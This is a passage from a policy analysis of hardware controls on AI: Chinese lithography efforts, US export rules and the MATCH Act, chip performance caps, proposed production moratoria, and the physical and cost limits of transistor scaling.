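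SMIC has used such machines well past their nominal limit. One exposure can print features of about 43 nm at k₁ = 0.3, two interleaved exposures about 21 nm, and four about 11 nm. SMIC makes 7 nm-class chips this way, including AI processors such as Huawei's Ascend 950. Each extra exposure takes machine time and adds another chance of misalignment. The Hindustan Times reports that industry insiders put SMIC's yield at only about 40%, compared with the usual 80%. At equal wafer cost, that would double the cost of each working chip, and the extra exposures also raise the cost of each wafer.

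This method may now have reached its limit. David Dai of the brokerage Bernstein says that Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have. Huawei still expects to match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm node by 2031, largely by shortening connections and packing circuits more tightly, according to the Russian report *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). That is a company's forecast about its own products. Such methods also raise a separate problem for a freeze, because they improve chips without a new node.

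Seven years of controls have kept China some way behind in chip manufacturing and made its best chips expensive, but it can still make AI chips. The controls probably achieved less than they could have because they came in stages, each with enough warning for Chinese firms to buy whatever was still legal.

### China's efforts to replace foreign machines

The controls also gave China a strong reason to build its own equipment. Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. A state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, has begun producing immersion DUV machines, with plans to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to The Standard's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*. The machines still need testing and remain far behind ASML's, but they would give SMIC an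 alternative if the West stopped servicing its existing ones.

A Chinese EUV machine is much further off. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype early that year. According to Jacobs's summary of the report in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, former ASML engineers helped build it, partly with components from older ASML, Nikon and Canon machines, some of them bought at auction. The prototype generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip, and its optics lagged behind Zeiss's. The government wants working chips from it in 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

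Public evidence about the light source suggests that even 2030 may be optimistic for volume production. In autumn 2026 Landau Flint, which grew out of research at Tsinghua University, showed a prototype at a Shanghai trade fair. One of its sources delivers just over 15 watts of EUV light and has run continuously for more than 100 hours, according to *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026). EUV mass production became viable in 2018 with sources of over 125 watts, and commercial machines now have more than 400. Staff at the fair said that series production was three to five years away. The secret project in Shenzhen may have a better light source.

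*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* estimates that copying the AI chip supply chain would take more than a decade, and China's record so far fits that estimate. If the first working chips come in 2030, eleven years will have passed since the blocked sale, even though China had salvaged machines and experienced engineers to learn from. Outsiders may still misjudge how far such a project has come. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in 2025, the year the Shenzhen team completed its prototype, that China would need "many, many years" to reach this stage.

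### The rules in late 2026

Maintenance is the largest gap in the present controls. The United States bars Applied Materials, Lam and KLA from servicing equipment in advanced Chinese fabs, but ASML and Tokyo Electron may still do so, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* The US executive branch has not substantively changed its equipment controls since December 2024.

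Members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 to close the gap. The early text, as described in Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, would ban exports of immersion DUV machines to anywhere in China, restrict equipment, spare parts and service for five named Chinese firms, and give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt equivalent rules. If they refused, the United States would claim jurisdiction over foreign machines that contain American technology. An amendment soon removed a ban on one type of etching machine. By December, according to the Hindustan Times, allies would have eight months to comply.

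In early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act, which has passed every year for half a century, but the bill was not yet law. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that ASML and others would need American permission to service restricted machines in China. This was an important concession, because earlier versions would have banned such servicing.

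The Dutch government has formally rejected the bill and wants to keep deciding export licences case by case. It has also tightened domestic controls by requiring universities and research institutes to screen foreign staff who might gain access to sensitive technology. The European Union backs the Dutch on the MATCH Act. Its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said on 30 November that allies must agree on controls rather than impose them on each other, according to finanzen.at's *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (2026).

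Some critics think a service ban would help China. A lithography veteran who writes as Lithos Graphein told the Hindustan Times that the abandoned machines would probably pass to Aishengna, which could take them apart and hire the local engineers who used to maintain them. Fouquet argues that Chinese customers have little reason to develop alternatives while they can still buy from ASML. Up to $9 billion of Chinese sales are at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), so he has an obvious interest in saying this. Local suppliers' market share has grown since 2021, which is consistent with his argument, but Beijing wanted its own chip industry anyway.

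### From one country to all of them

The controls on China deny machines to one country while others advance. A universal node freeze would stop the others as well, which should make it easier to enforce in one respect. A country that wanted to go beyond the permitted node would have no machine to copy, whereas the Shenzhen team had finished machines to study, used parts to buy and ASML veterans to hire. It would have to invent the next machine and develop its supply chain, presumably more slowly than China has copied the last one. Other governments would then have many years to respond, if they noticed the project.

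SMIC's workaround is the greater danger because it needs no new machine. A chipmaker with EUV could use the same method from a far better starting point. Its yield would fall, and a company selling phone chips might decide the method wasn't worthwhile, but a government seeking a military or strategic advantage might accept a 40% yield.

The political precedent is much weaker than the technical one. The Netherlands has given up some sales to one customer while ASML kept developing better machines for everyone else. Under a universal freeze, the Netherlands would have to halt ASML's most advanced products. Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, which together accounted for 76% of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026, would have to give up the nodes their own companies have planned. The Dutch are already resisting a bill that covers about a fifth of ASML's revenue.

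Negotiators would also have to decide where the freeze leaves China. Keeping every country at its current node would leave China permanently behind, so it seems to have little reason to sign. If every country could advance to the best node already in use, China could lawfully finish its own EUV machine, and ASML would no longer be the only supplier to control. As a compromise, Chinese fabs could be sold machines for nodes up to the frozen one if China ended its domestic programme. That might work if Fouquet is right about incentives, but it would also give China the equipment that Washington has spent seven years denying it, allowing it to make many more AI chips.

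The Dutch government could currently block most of the world's progress towards new nodes by refusing ASML export licences, even if China objected. Once China can make EUV machines in quantity, perhaps in the early 2030s, a freeze on new nodes will hold only with its consent. Tightening the current controls slows Chinese chipmakers, but it may also lead China to mass-produce its own EUV machines sooner.

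## Limiting chip performance and chip output by rule

Even if governments controlled lithography machines, fabs could still design stronger AI chips at their existing nodes and make more of them. A performance cap would legally limit how powerful a single chip could be. An output limit would cap the number of new AI chips made or, as a production moratorium, stop their production altogether. The United States has used performance limits to control exports since 2022, but a production moratorium has so far only been proposed.

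### How regulators measure a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office in the US Commerce Department that writes export rules, grades chips by total processing performance, or TPP. The Federal Register (2025) gives the definition:

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the numbers

Including the bit length makes it possible to compare chips that work at different levels of precision, a problem Aguirre raised for caps on training. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip offers several precisions, its TPP is the highest result. BIS uses the manufacturer's advertised peak speed.

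Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, based on the adviser Divyansh Kaushik's estimate in Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work* that 790 million TPP is equivalent to nearly 50,000 H100s. MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities would be about 250,000 TPP.

BIS also uses performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

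Only area with modern "non-planar" transistors counts, so a designer can't dilute the figure by adding cheap, old-fashioned silicon.

For a hardware freeze, density matters more than TPP. Under a TPP cap alone, a manufacturer could make the same legal chip smaller and cheaper every year, so price-performance would keep improving. Processing power per dollar of silicon is proportional to density divided by the cost per square millimetre. If density couldn't rise, compute would get cheaper only if silicon got cheaper or sellers cut their margins.

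### Chips designed to fit the rules

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for export to China only if it reached the equivalent of 4,800 TPP and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second, the transfer rate given in ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both conditions, so Nvidia kept their processing power, slowed their links, and sold the exempt versions in China as the A800 and H800.

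Within a year the Bureau of Industry and Security decided that this exemption was too generous. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) reports that some chips outside the 2022 limits had "nearly comparable AI model training capability". According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023), the new rule dropped the link-speed test, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. The rule also added limits on density. The last column of the table divides TPP by the density limit to show how much silicon an exempt chip would need.

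| TPP of a data-centre chip | Density at which controls begin | Silicon needed to stay exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,600 | No limit | Any amount |
| 1,600 to 2,399 | 3.2 | 500 to 750 mm² |
| 2,400 to 4,799 | 1.6 | 1,500 to 3,000 mm² |
| 4,800 or more | Controlled at any density | None is enough |

Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit these limits. A chip just under 2,400 TPP has less than a sixth of the H100's processing power. However, the 2023 limits did not cover memory speed, which matters a great deal for inference, so Nvidia could give the H20 fast memory. Both times, the company reduced only the specifications that BIS limited. Chip designers would presumably respond to a worldwide performance cap the same way.

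### Why weaker chips can still form a strong cluster

The processing power of a cluster is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the TPP of each. The table shows how many chips it would take to perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, assuming 16-bit arithmetic and chips that achieve 40% of their peak speed. The largest training runs have probably used more than 10²⁶ operations.

| Chip | Number needed |
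|---|---|
| H100 (about 15,800 TPP) | 29,000 |
| Just under 4,800 TPP | 96,000 |
| Just under 2,400 TPP | 193,000 |
| Just under 1,600 TPP | 289,000 |

A cluster of weak chips costs more to buy, power and connect, but a large company or a government could afford it. BIS introduced the density limit to stop buyers from building such clusters. The limit makes this workaround more expensive, because exempt chips use more silicon for the same work, but it doesn't apply to chips below 1,600 TPP. Even if a cap made every chip ten times weaker, algorithmic progress at 3x a year would make up for that in about two years.

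A limit on link speed would hurt large clusters more. During training, each chip repeatedly works on its share of the calculation and exchanges results with the others. With slow links, chips spend more time waiting, and at some point adding more chips hardly helps. The 2022 test was too loose to achieve this and applied only to strong chips. A useful limit would have to be much lower and also cover weak AI chips. Even then, better methods of training across scattered computers would make the limit less effective, which is one reason PauseAI wants to restrict publication of such methods.

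Memory speed limits how fast a trained model can run, because the hardware has to read the model's parameters from memory to produce each token. If a model has 100 billion parameters of one byte each, a chip that reads 6,500 gigabytes a second can produce at most 65 tokens a second for any one user. The chip can serve many users in the same pass, but this doesn't speed up the output for each user. A memory limit would act somewhat like Aguirre's cap on running speed. An owner could get around it by splitting the model across several chips, each reading its own part, but those chips would need fast links. A memory limit would therefore work much better together with a link limit than alone.

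### Export limits at the end of 2026

The US government has since raised the ceiling for China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials have considered exports case by case since January if the chip has less than 21,000 TPP and less than 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. This covers Nvidia's H200. The TPP limit is more than four times the 4,800 at which BIS previously presumed it would refuse a licence. An independent American laboratory must test samples before shipment. The seller may also ship China no more than half as many units of a product as it ships to customers in the United States, so the allowance for China grows when American customers buy more.

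According to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*, Nvidia may sell the H20 and H200 to vetted Chinese firms, subject to a 25% tariff on eligible chips, but may not sell its newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. It has nevertheless stopped selling the H20 and H200 there. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the third quarter and announced in November, without giving a reason, that it had ended the shipments.

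A rule in force since 19 November 2026 addresses clusters. As Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains, exporters need a licence to supply any data centre in the world that gives companies from China and certain other countries remote access to more than 12 million TPP. Data centres that pool their computing count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a cluster across sites. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the rule can also cover a data centre that starts serving these customers after its chips are installed.

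Twelve million TPP is about 750 H100s, according to an estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% of peak speed, a cluster of that size would take about 39 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, the level above which MIRI's treaty would ban training. It would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶. The threshold would therefore block frontier training but not the smaller runs that worry MIRI.

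All these limits apply only to some buyers. Nvidia sells stronger chips to others, and those chips can reach the restricted buyers. The Indian Express describes research that found patterns in Chinese models suggesting that developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips. A worldwide performance cap would be easier to enforce against such leaks, because nobody could legally make the stronger chips. But the US government would have to accept the cap for its own companies, and it raised the limit for China even though that limit never restricted American access.

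### Limiting the number of chips

An output limit directly restricts the total computing power of the chips produced. It has to count total processing performance (TPP) rather than the number of chips, or manufacturers would make fewer but more powerful chips. The limit could be a fixed yearly quota for fabs or a complete halt to production.

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) propose the complete halt, which they call the Chip Production Moratorium. All three work at MIRI, and Scher and Abecassis also wrote the later draft treaty that lets monitored fabs keep producing. Their premise is that the hardware needed for dangerous AI may not exist yet. They cite forecasts that AI compute will grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030, and they expect near-term progress to depend on that growth. If production stopped, AI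 developers would be limited to the chips they already had.

Barnett and colleagues think the plan is feasible because a few dozen very expensive and fragile fabs make the chips. Governments would watch for new fabs being built, restrict equipment and materials, inspect existing fabs, and shut some of them down. Barnett and colleagues think the technology for detecting new fabs and confirming shutdowns is ready, but that inspections of working fabs still need significant effort. They argue that rival states could easily check each other's compliance. This claim depends on how well inspectors can tell a closed fab from a working one. They also write that one country might impose the moratorium alone as a last resort, and that this possibility could encourage its rivals to cooperate.

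The United States already has one suitable tool. Under the November 2026 rule, a fab needs a licence to hand over certain advanced AI chips if BIS has not approved or authorised their designer. In a moratorium, BIS could stop approving designers and refuse the licences. That would give the US government control over fabs that depend on American technology, though not over Chinese fabs willing to defy it.

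A quota would cause less disruption than a moratorium and might achieve nearly as much. If the stock of chips grows tenfold every two years, the past year's production makes up about two-thirds of it. If a quota held annual production at that level and no chips wore out, the stock after five years would be about 4.4 times today's, compared with roughly a hundred times in the forecast that Barnett and colleagues cite. If algorithms improve 3x a year, a 4.4-fold increase in chips has the same effect as a little over a year of algorithmic progress, so a moratorium would gain about that much extra time. A moratorium would also probably make chips more expensive, whereas a quota might only slow the fall in their price.

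### Could a moratorium buy decades?

Barnett and colleagues write that limits on existing chips and on algorithmic research would help but "may not be necessary to delay dangerous AI by decades". This is hard to reconcile with the estimates of algorithmic progress, because algorithms that improve 3x a year would triple what existing chips can do each year, even during a moratorium.

Suppose that in mid-2025 the world's chips fell short of what dangerous AI required by some factor. The table shows how many years closing that gap would take. It assumes that the stock of chips grows tenfold every two years until a moratorium begins, that algorithms improve 3x a year throughout, and that developers can always use the same share of the chips.

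| Shortfall in mid-2025 | No moratorium | Moratorium from the end of 2026 | Moratorium from mid-2025 | Algorithmic progress at which a moratorium from mid-2025 lasts 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100x | 2.0 years | 2.6 years | 4.2 years | 1.26x a year |
| 10,000x | 4.1 years | 6.8 years | 8.4 years | 1.58x a year |
| 1,000,000x | 6.1 years | 11.0 years | 12.6 years | 2.0x a year |

Even if the moratorium started immediately, with a millionfold shortfall in compute, it would fail in less than thirteen years. It can last for decades only if algorithmic progress slows sharply. That might happen without a research freeze, since researchers would have no new chips for their experiments, but Barnett and colleagues' claim depends on this. Old chips would also wear out, which would help the moratorium last somewhat longer.

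They acknowledge that the plan depends on how soon governments adopt it. In the table, waiting from mid-2025 until the end of 2026 shortens the protection by about a year and a half, whatever the shortfall. If the shortfall were only a hundredfold, a moratorium that began now would provide about seven months of protection.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of older-generation chips to China in one quarter, under license, despite export controls. At $26,000 each, the price of an H100 in 2025, those sales would correspond to about 90,000 H100s. The true number is lower if the H200 costs more, but nobody knows by how much. Since 29,000 H100s would be enough for a large training run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, that quarter's sales could supply about three such runs.

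The premise also depends on what counts as dangerous. Barnett and colleagues worry about misuse, such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, as well as loss of control, and these dangers may arise at different levels of capability. Once a model that can do serious harm exists, stopping chip production hardly affects it, because inference takes so few chips. They acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that governments would then have to restrict inference. The moratorium is therefore a plan against AI considerably more capable than today's. The paper offers a separate plan for governments that act late, which relies on monitoring existing chips.

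### Where AI chips end and consumer chips begin

Any limit on AI chips has to distinguish them from the graphics chips in gaming computers, which do the same kind of arithmetic. BIS does this partly by purpose, exempting chips below 4,800 TPP that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres. In 2023, exporters could still send stronger consumer chips to China if they notified BIS and it raised no objection within 25 days.

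This boundary depends on how manufacturers market a chip, which doesn't determine how buyers use it. Fifty-three gaming cards just below 4,800 TPP have more processing power than the 16 H100s that MIRI would allow outside monitored facilities. They would make a poor cluster if their links were slow, but patient developers might still use them. The exemption is reasonable for export controls meant to keep China from building huge clusters, but too generous for a treaty that would limit unmonitored clusters to 16 H100s.

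Physical features make a better boundary because an inspector can check them at the factory. BIS already tells fabs to presume that a logic chip made at the 16/14 nm node or below is a controlled data-centre chip, unless an approved company attests otherwise. In the Federal Register version of the rule, one way to overcome the presumption is to show that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, but only for packages without high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips use. A fab can estimate the count from the chip's area and the transistor density of the process, without relying on what the customer says. In November 2026 BIS made the presumption harder to overcome for designers from China and several other countries.

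A production moratorium could use the same markers, along with fast links between chips. It would halt production of chips that combine many transistors with high-bandwidth memory or fast links, but not of phone chips or most gaming cards. BIS raises its transistor limit so that ordinary chips can improve without coming under control, but a moratorium could not do the same, because consumer chips would gradually become as powerful as the AI chips it had halted.

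Even with a fixed boundary, after about three and a half years of algorithmic progress at 3x a year, one gaming card of just under 4,800 TPP could do work that now requires 16 H100s. Governments would then have to monitor gaming cards or limit their sale. Barnett and colleagues list this measure among their options but rate its technological readiness as low.

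## How much progress physics and cost still allow in transistors

Node freezes and performance caps matter only if chips would otherwise keep improving. Transistors cannot shrink forever, and each new process node costs more and improves chips less than the last. If progress is about to end on its own, a freeze might sacrifice very little, or governments might not need one.

### Four trends under one name

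Moore's law, in the usual version given by an article in the magazine Asterisk, is that the number of transistors a given price buys on a chip doubles about every two years. People use the name for at least four trends, which no longer move together: density (transistors per square millimetre), energy per operation (which determines how much electricity a calculation takes and how much heat the chip gives off), speed (how often the transistors switch each second), and cost per transistor.

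Asterisk dates the end of rising speeds to 2004 and the end of falling costs to 2011, when the 28 nm node arrived. The energy figures in the table come from Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. (CMOS is the standard way of building digital circuits from transistors.)

| Trend | Earlier | More recently |
|---|---|---|
| Density | Doubled about every 2.5 years | About 1.2x from TSMC's 2025 node to its 2028 node |
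| Operations per unit of energy | Doubled every 1.5 years until 2000 | Doubled every 2.7 years |
| Switching speed | Rose with each node | Roughly flat since 2004 |
| Cost per transistor | Fell with each node | Flat or rising since 2011 |

### Why chips stopped getting faster

Until the early 2000s, smaller transistors were also faster and gave off no more heat for their size, a pattern known as Dennard scaling. The power a transistor uses is roughly proportional to

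capacitance × voltage² × switching frequency

where capacitance is the charge that the transistor and its wires hold per volt. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension to 0.7 of its former size. Capacitance falls to 0.7, the engineers can cut the voltage to 0.7, and the transistor can switch about 1.4 times as often. Its power then halves, and so does its area. The chip runs 40% faster and produces no more heat per square millimetre.

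Voltage stopped falling in step with transistor size because of leakage, the current that passes through a transistor when it is off. Even in an ideal transistor at room temperature, leakage grows tenfold for every 60 millivolts cut from the voltage that separates "off" from "on". If the voltage stays the same, the shrink described above doubles the heat per square millimetre. Manufacturers therefore stopped raising speeds and used the extra transistors to do more calculations in parallel, which suits AI very well.

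Leakage could have become the main use of power. According to Ho and colleagues, it rose from about 0.01% of the power used for switching at the 1,000 nm node to roughly 10% at 100 nm. They calculate that if the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100 leaked as much as older flat transistors, they would leak 520 watts in total, on a chip designed for 700. The industry solved this in the 2010s with FinFETs, transistors whose channel is a thin upright fin. The gate, which turns the current on and off, wraps around three sides of the fin. The same calculation for FinFETs gives a total of about a hundredth of a watt.

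### New transistors and stubborn memory cells

The newest nodes use gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate completely surrounds the channel and can shut it off more tightly. Manufacturers are also introducing backside power delivery, which moves the power wires to the back of the wafer. This leaves more room for signal wires on the front and reduces the voltage lost on the way to the transistors.

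Neither change shrinks memory cells much. AI chips keep data close to their arithmetic circuits in SRAM, a fast memory that normally uses six transistors per bit. A product manager at the design company Synopsys, quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Memory Wall Gets Higher*, says that reading and writing place conflicting demands on these transistors, and that random variation between them limits how small they can get. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) reports that the memory cell in N3E, one of TSMC's 3 nm-class processes, was the same size as in its 5 nm process, 0.021 square micrometres. Logic circuits became 1.6 to 1.7 times denser over the same step, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 3nm Node*. If memory takes up half of a chip and doesn't shrink, a 1.6x gain in logic density makes the whole chip only 1.23 times denser.

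Gate-all-around transistors have made SRAM somewhat denser. Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* gives the SRAM cell in TSMC's N2 process an area of 0.0175 square micrometres, 17% smaller than before. IEEE Spectrum's *Intel, Synopsys, TSMC All Unveil Record Memory Densities* (2025) also credits the new transistors with the higher density but gives the cell area as 0.021 square micrometres, so some of the gain may come from the circuits around the cells.

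### What the 2026 roadmap promises

TSMC's published plans now extend to 2029. The table gives the figures in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026).

| Process | Volume production | Compared with | Density | Power at the same speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A16 | 2027 | N2P, a version of N2 | 1.07x to 1.10x | 15% to 20% lower |
| A14 | 2028 | N2 | 1.2x | 25% to 30% lower |
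| A13 | 2029 | A14 | 1.06x | Not published |
| A12 | 2029 | A16 | Higher, no figure given | Lower, no figure given |

In July 2026 TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, reaffirmed that A14 would enter mass production in 2028 and its successors, A13 and A12, in 2029, and said that the technology keeps getting more complex (TechNews, *魏哲家曝先進製程進度！A14 於 2028 年量產，A13 與 A12 接棒 2029 年登場*, 2026). After A12, TSMC seems likely to stack the two kinds of transistor in a CMOS circuit instead of placing them side by side. 大原's *TSMCも次世代「CFET」の全貌を披露！ Forksheetスキップの背景と、世界最小6T SRAM実証で見えた2030年への布石* (2026) reports that the company has already shown a working memory cell of this type. Stacking two transistors could at best double density once, and the next doubling would need more layers, which are harder to cool.

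TSMC's N2 process is 1.15 times as dense as N3E, which entered production in late 2023, and A14 will be about 1.4 times as dense as N3E. At the old rate, density would have risen three- to fourfold between N3E and A14. TSMC's figures are for a typical mixture of logic, memory and analogue circuits, and the gain for logic alone is only slightly larger.

The roadmap also separates AI chips from phone chips more clearly than before. TSMC intends A16 and A12 for data centres, and A14 and A13 for phones and other consumer devices. Only the data-centre nodes have backside power. A node freeze could therefore ban backside power, which an inspector could see in a finished chip, while letting phone chips advance. But designers could still build AI chips on the phone nodes, and A14 would use much less power than N2.

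### How much room is left

Ho and colleagues estimate how many operations a CMOS chip could ever perform with a given amount of energy. They add up the two main uses of energy in a calculation:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

The estimate uses a range for each quantity, based on physics and existing chips. The energy per switch is Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, multiplied by 10 to 100 for reliability. The number of switches per operation ranges from 30, for a bare multiplier circuit, to 3,000, for one with a lot of control circuitry. The voltage ranges from 0.1 to 0.6 volts, compared with about 0.7 today. The estimate then uses many random combinations of values from these ranges.

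The central estimate of the limit is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. Assuming a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, that leaves room for about a 207-fold improvement over the H100, with a range of about 40-fold to 1,000-fold at one standard deviation either way. If efficiency kept doubling every 2.7 years, it would reach the central estimate around 2043, the low end of the range around 2036, and the high end around 2049.

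The estimate depends heavily on voltage because the energy used in the wires varies with the square of the voltage. Going from 0.7 to 0.1 volts would cut that energy by a factor of 49, while stopping at 0.5 would cut it only by a factor of two. Ho and colleagues cite researchers who think that practical chips need at least 0.5 volts. If they are right, the lower end of the range is more likely, and the obstacle is the same one that ended Dennard scaling. The estimate leaves out reversible computing, which would recover the energy that chips now lose as heat, as well as optical links and circuits that calculate inside the memory. Any of these might exceed the limit, though none has yet replaced ordinary chips.

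The energy limit also sets a minimum price for computing. The electricity to run a $30,000 H100 for five years would cost about $3,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If chips became free but efficiency stayed at the H100's level, computing would still cost about a tenth of what it does now. With a 207-fold gain in efficiency, the electricity for the same work would cost about $15.

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* forecasts a much earlier end, with graphics chips (GPUs) ceasing to improve between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second on 32-bit numbers. In its model of 1,948 GPUs released from 2006 to 2021, transistor size and the number of cores, the small processors that work in parallel, account for nearly all of the progress. The forecast extends both trends until transistors can't shrink any further, around 2030, and designers can't build a core from fewer transistors,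 around 2033.

This forecast is weak evidence of when AI chips will stop improving. It leaves out stacked chips and tensor cores, the specialised circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI. With tensor cores, the H100 already performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. The forecast also measures transistor size by the name of the process node, because names and real dimensions used to shrink together. They may not in future. At the 3 nm node the gates are about 48 nm apart, and a 2022 industry roadmap projects that this spacing will fall only to 38 nm by 2037. Node names could therefore reach the forecast's limit of 0.7 nm while the transistors hardly shrink.

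Others think that a lot of room remains. Density kept close to its trend for half a century, despite repeated predictions that it would stop. Around 2000 the industry's roadmap listed problems with no known solution on the way to 100 nm, and chips have since become several hundred times denser. According to a 2021 analysis cited by Epoch AI, a further 20- to 100-fold gain in density is probably achievable, depending on whether manufacturers can stack circuits successfully. The historical record is a good reason to distrust predictions of the year in which progress will end. But the trend held only until about 2021, and TSMC's figures since then fall well short of it. The industry may still have plenty of room for progress but achieve it only slowly and at great expense.

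### What each step costs

The cost of a leading fab has doubled roughly every six years since 1998 and reached as much as $20 billion in the early 2020s. Equipment has become more expensive too. Tom's Hardware quotes Kevin Zhang, a senior TSMC executive, as calling High-NA lithography "very, very expensive". Lapedus writes in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* that the gain in performance for the price shrinks with every new process.

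Research has become harder as well. Bloom, Jones and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. An earlier version of the paper put the decline in research productivity at about 6.8% a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017). At that rate, the industry has to double its research effort every ten years to keep density growing at the same pace.

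Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment from a Washington research centre, objects that this is hardly surprising. Chips had doubled in density about 25 times since the early 1970s, so the latest doubling added tens of millions of times as many transistors per unit of area as the first. This is a fair objection to calling the trend a failure of research, but it doesn't change the cost of the next doubling, which is what matters for a freeze. If chipmakers' revenue stopped growing, they could no longer pay for ever more researchers, and progress would slow even if physics still allowed much denser chips.

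### Would a natural slowdown make a freeze cheap?

Someone could argue that a node freeze is now worthwhile because the world would give up little and only a few companies would have to agree. That loss depends on how much further transistors can improve and how fast the industry would improve them. The table shows what a ten-year freeze at N2 would prevent if progress otherwise continued at TSMC's current pace or at the historical pace.

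| Pace without a freeze | Density after ten years | Operations per unit of energy after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC's step from N2 to A14, repeated every three years | 1.8x | About 3x |
| Historical trend | 16x | 13x |

The historical figure for energy includes better chip designs, which a node freeze alone would not prevent.

At TSMC's pace, the freeze would give up little but also achieve little. If algorithms improve 3x a year, a 1.8x gain in density is equivalent to about half a year of algorithmic progress, and a 3x gain in energy efficiency to one year. At the historical pace, the freeze would hold back the equivalent of more than two years, but chip buyers would lose far more. The argument that a freeze would give up little therefore depends on assuming that there is little progress left to stop.

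TSMC is developing A14 for a 20% gain in density and a 25% to 30% saving in power, so it must expect customers to pay enough for even these small gains to cover the cost of very expensive factories. Electricity savings on that scale give the owner of a large data centre a good reason to oppose a freeze.

For now, only a few companies would need to agree to a halt, because TSMC, Samsung and Intel are the only ones at the leading edge. The number is small more because of cost than physics. However, a slowdown also gives others time to catch up. If the leaders' density rises only 1.4x in five years, a Chinese chipmaker that gets its own EUV machines in the 2030s will have a smaller gap to close than under the old trend. Governments that want to rely on the small number of companies would have to act before others catch up.

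### Would it make a freeze unnecessary?

Governments can't keep AI compute scarce just by waiting for transistors to reach their physical limits. This is true even if the most pessimistic estimates of how much transistors can still improve are correct, because AI also gets cheaper in ways that don't depend on smaller transistors.

Even if hardware stopped getting cheaper, algorithms improving 3x a year would make a given capability more than 200 times cheaper within five years. Electricity costs limit how cheap computing can get, but they wouldn't prevent this, since an algorithm that needs fewer operations also needs less electricity.

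Hardware could keep getting cheaper even if transistors did not. According to Epoch AI, operations per dollar doubled about every two and a half years for GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, a rate that gives a 16-fold gain over ten years. According to Asterisk's figures, the cost per transistor did not fall for most of that period. Those figures come from a single consultancy and may be too pessimistic. If they are roughly right, designers found ways to get much more computing out of each dollar's worth of transistors. This seems to have continued more recently, since AI chips' performance per dollar grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 while transistor density grew much more slowly. Designs and packaging can keep improving for a while after transistors stop shrinking.

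Developers can also make up for slow progress in chips by buying more of them and training for longer. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* points out that this is partly why training compute has grown far faster than Moore's law.

Asterisk's article, written when GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model, shows how badly a forecast can go wrong when it considers only one bottleneck. The article reported that the speed of ordinary computer memory had grown 30-fold in twenty years, while processing speed had grown 90,000-fold. If memory remained the limit, training compute could grow at most threefold by 2030, and GPT-5 would arrive in 2040. OpenAI released a model of that name in August 2025, though the name alone doesn't show how much compute it took. The article presented the memory-limited scenario as only one possibility and noted that better memory and more efficient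 algorithms could loosen the limit. A government that waited for transistors to stop improving would be assuming that nobody would find such ways around the limit.

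## Making better AI systems without a better process node

Nvidia's AI chips became about a thousand times faster at inference in roughly a decade, and the company's chief scientist, Bill Dally, attributes only a factor of 2.5 to better manufacturing. A node freeze would not block the other sources of progress, although designers have largely used up some of them.

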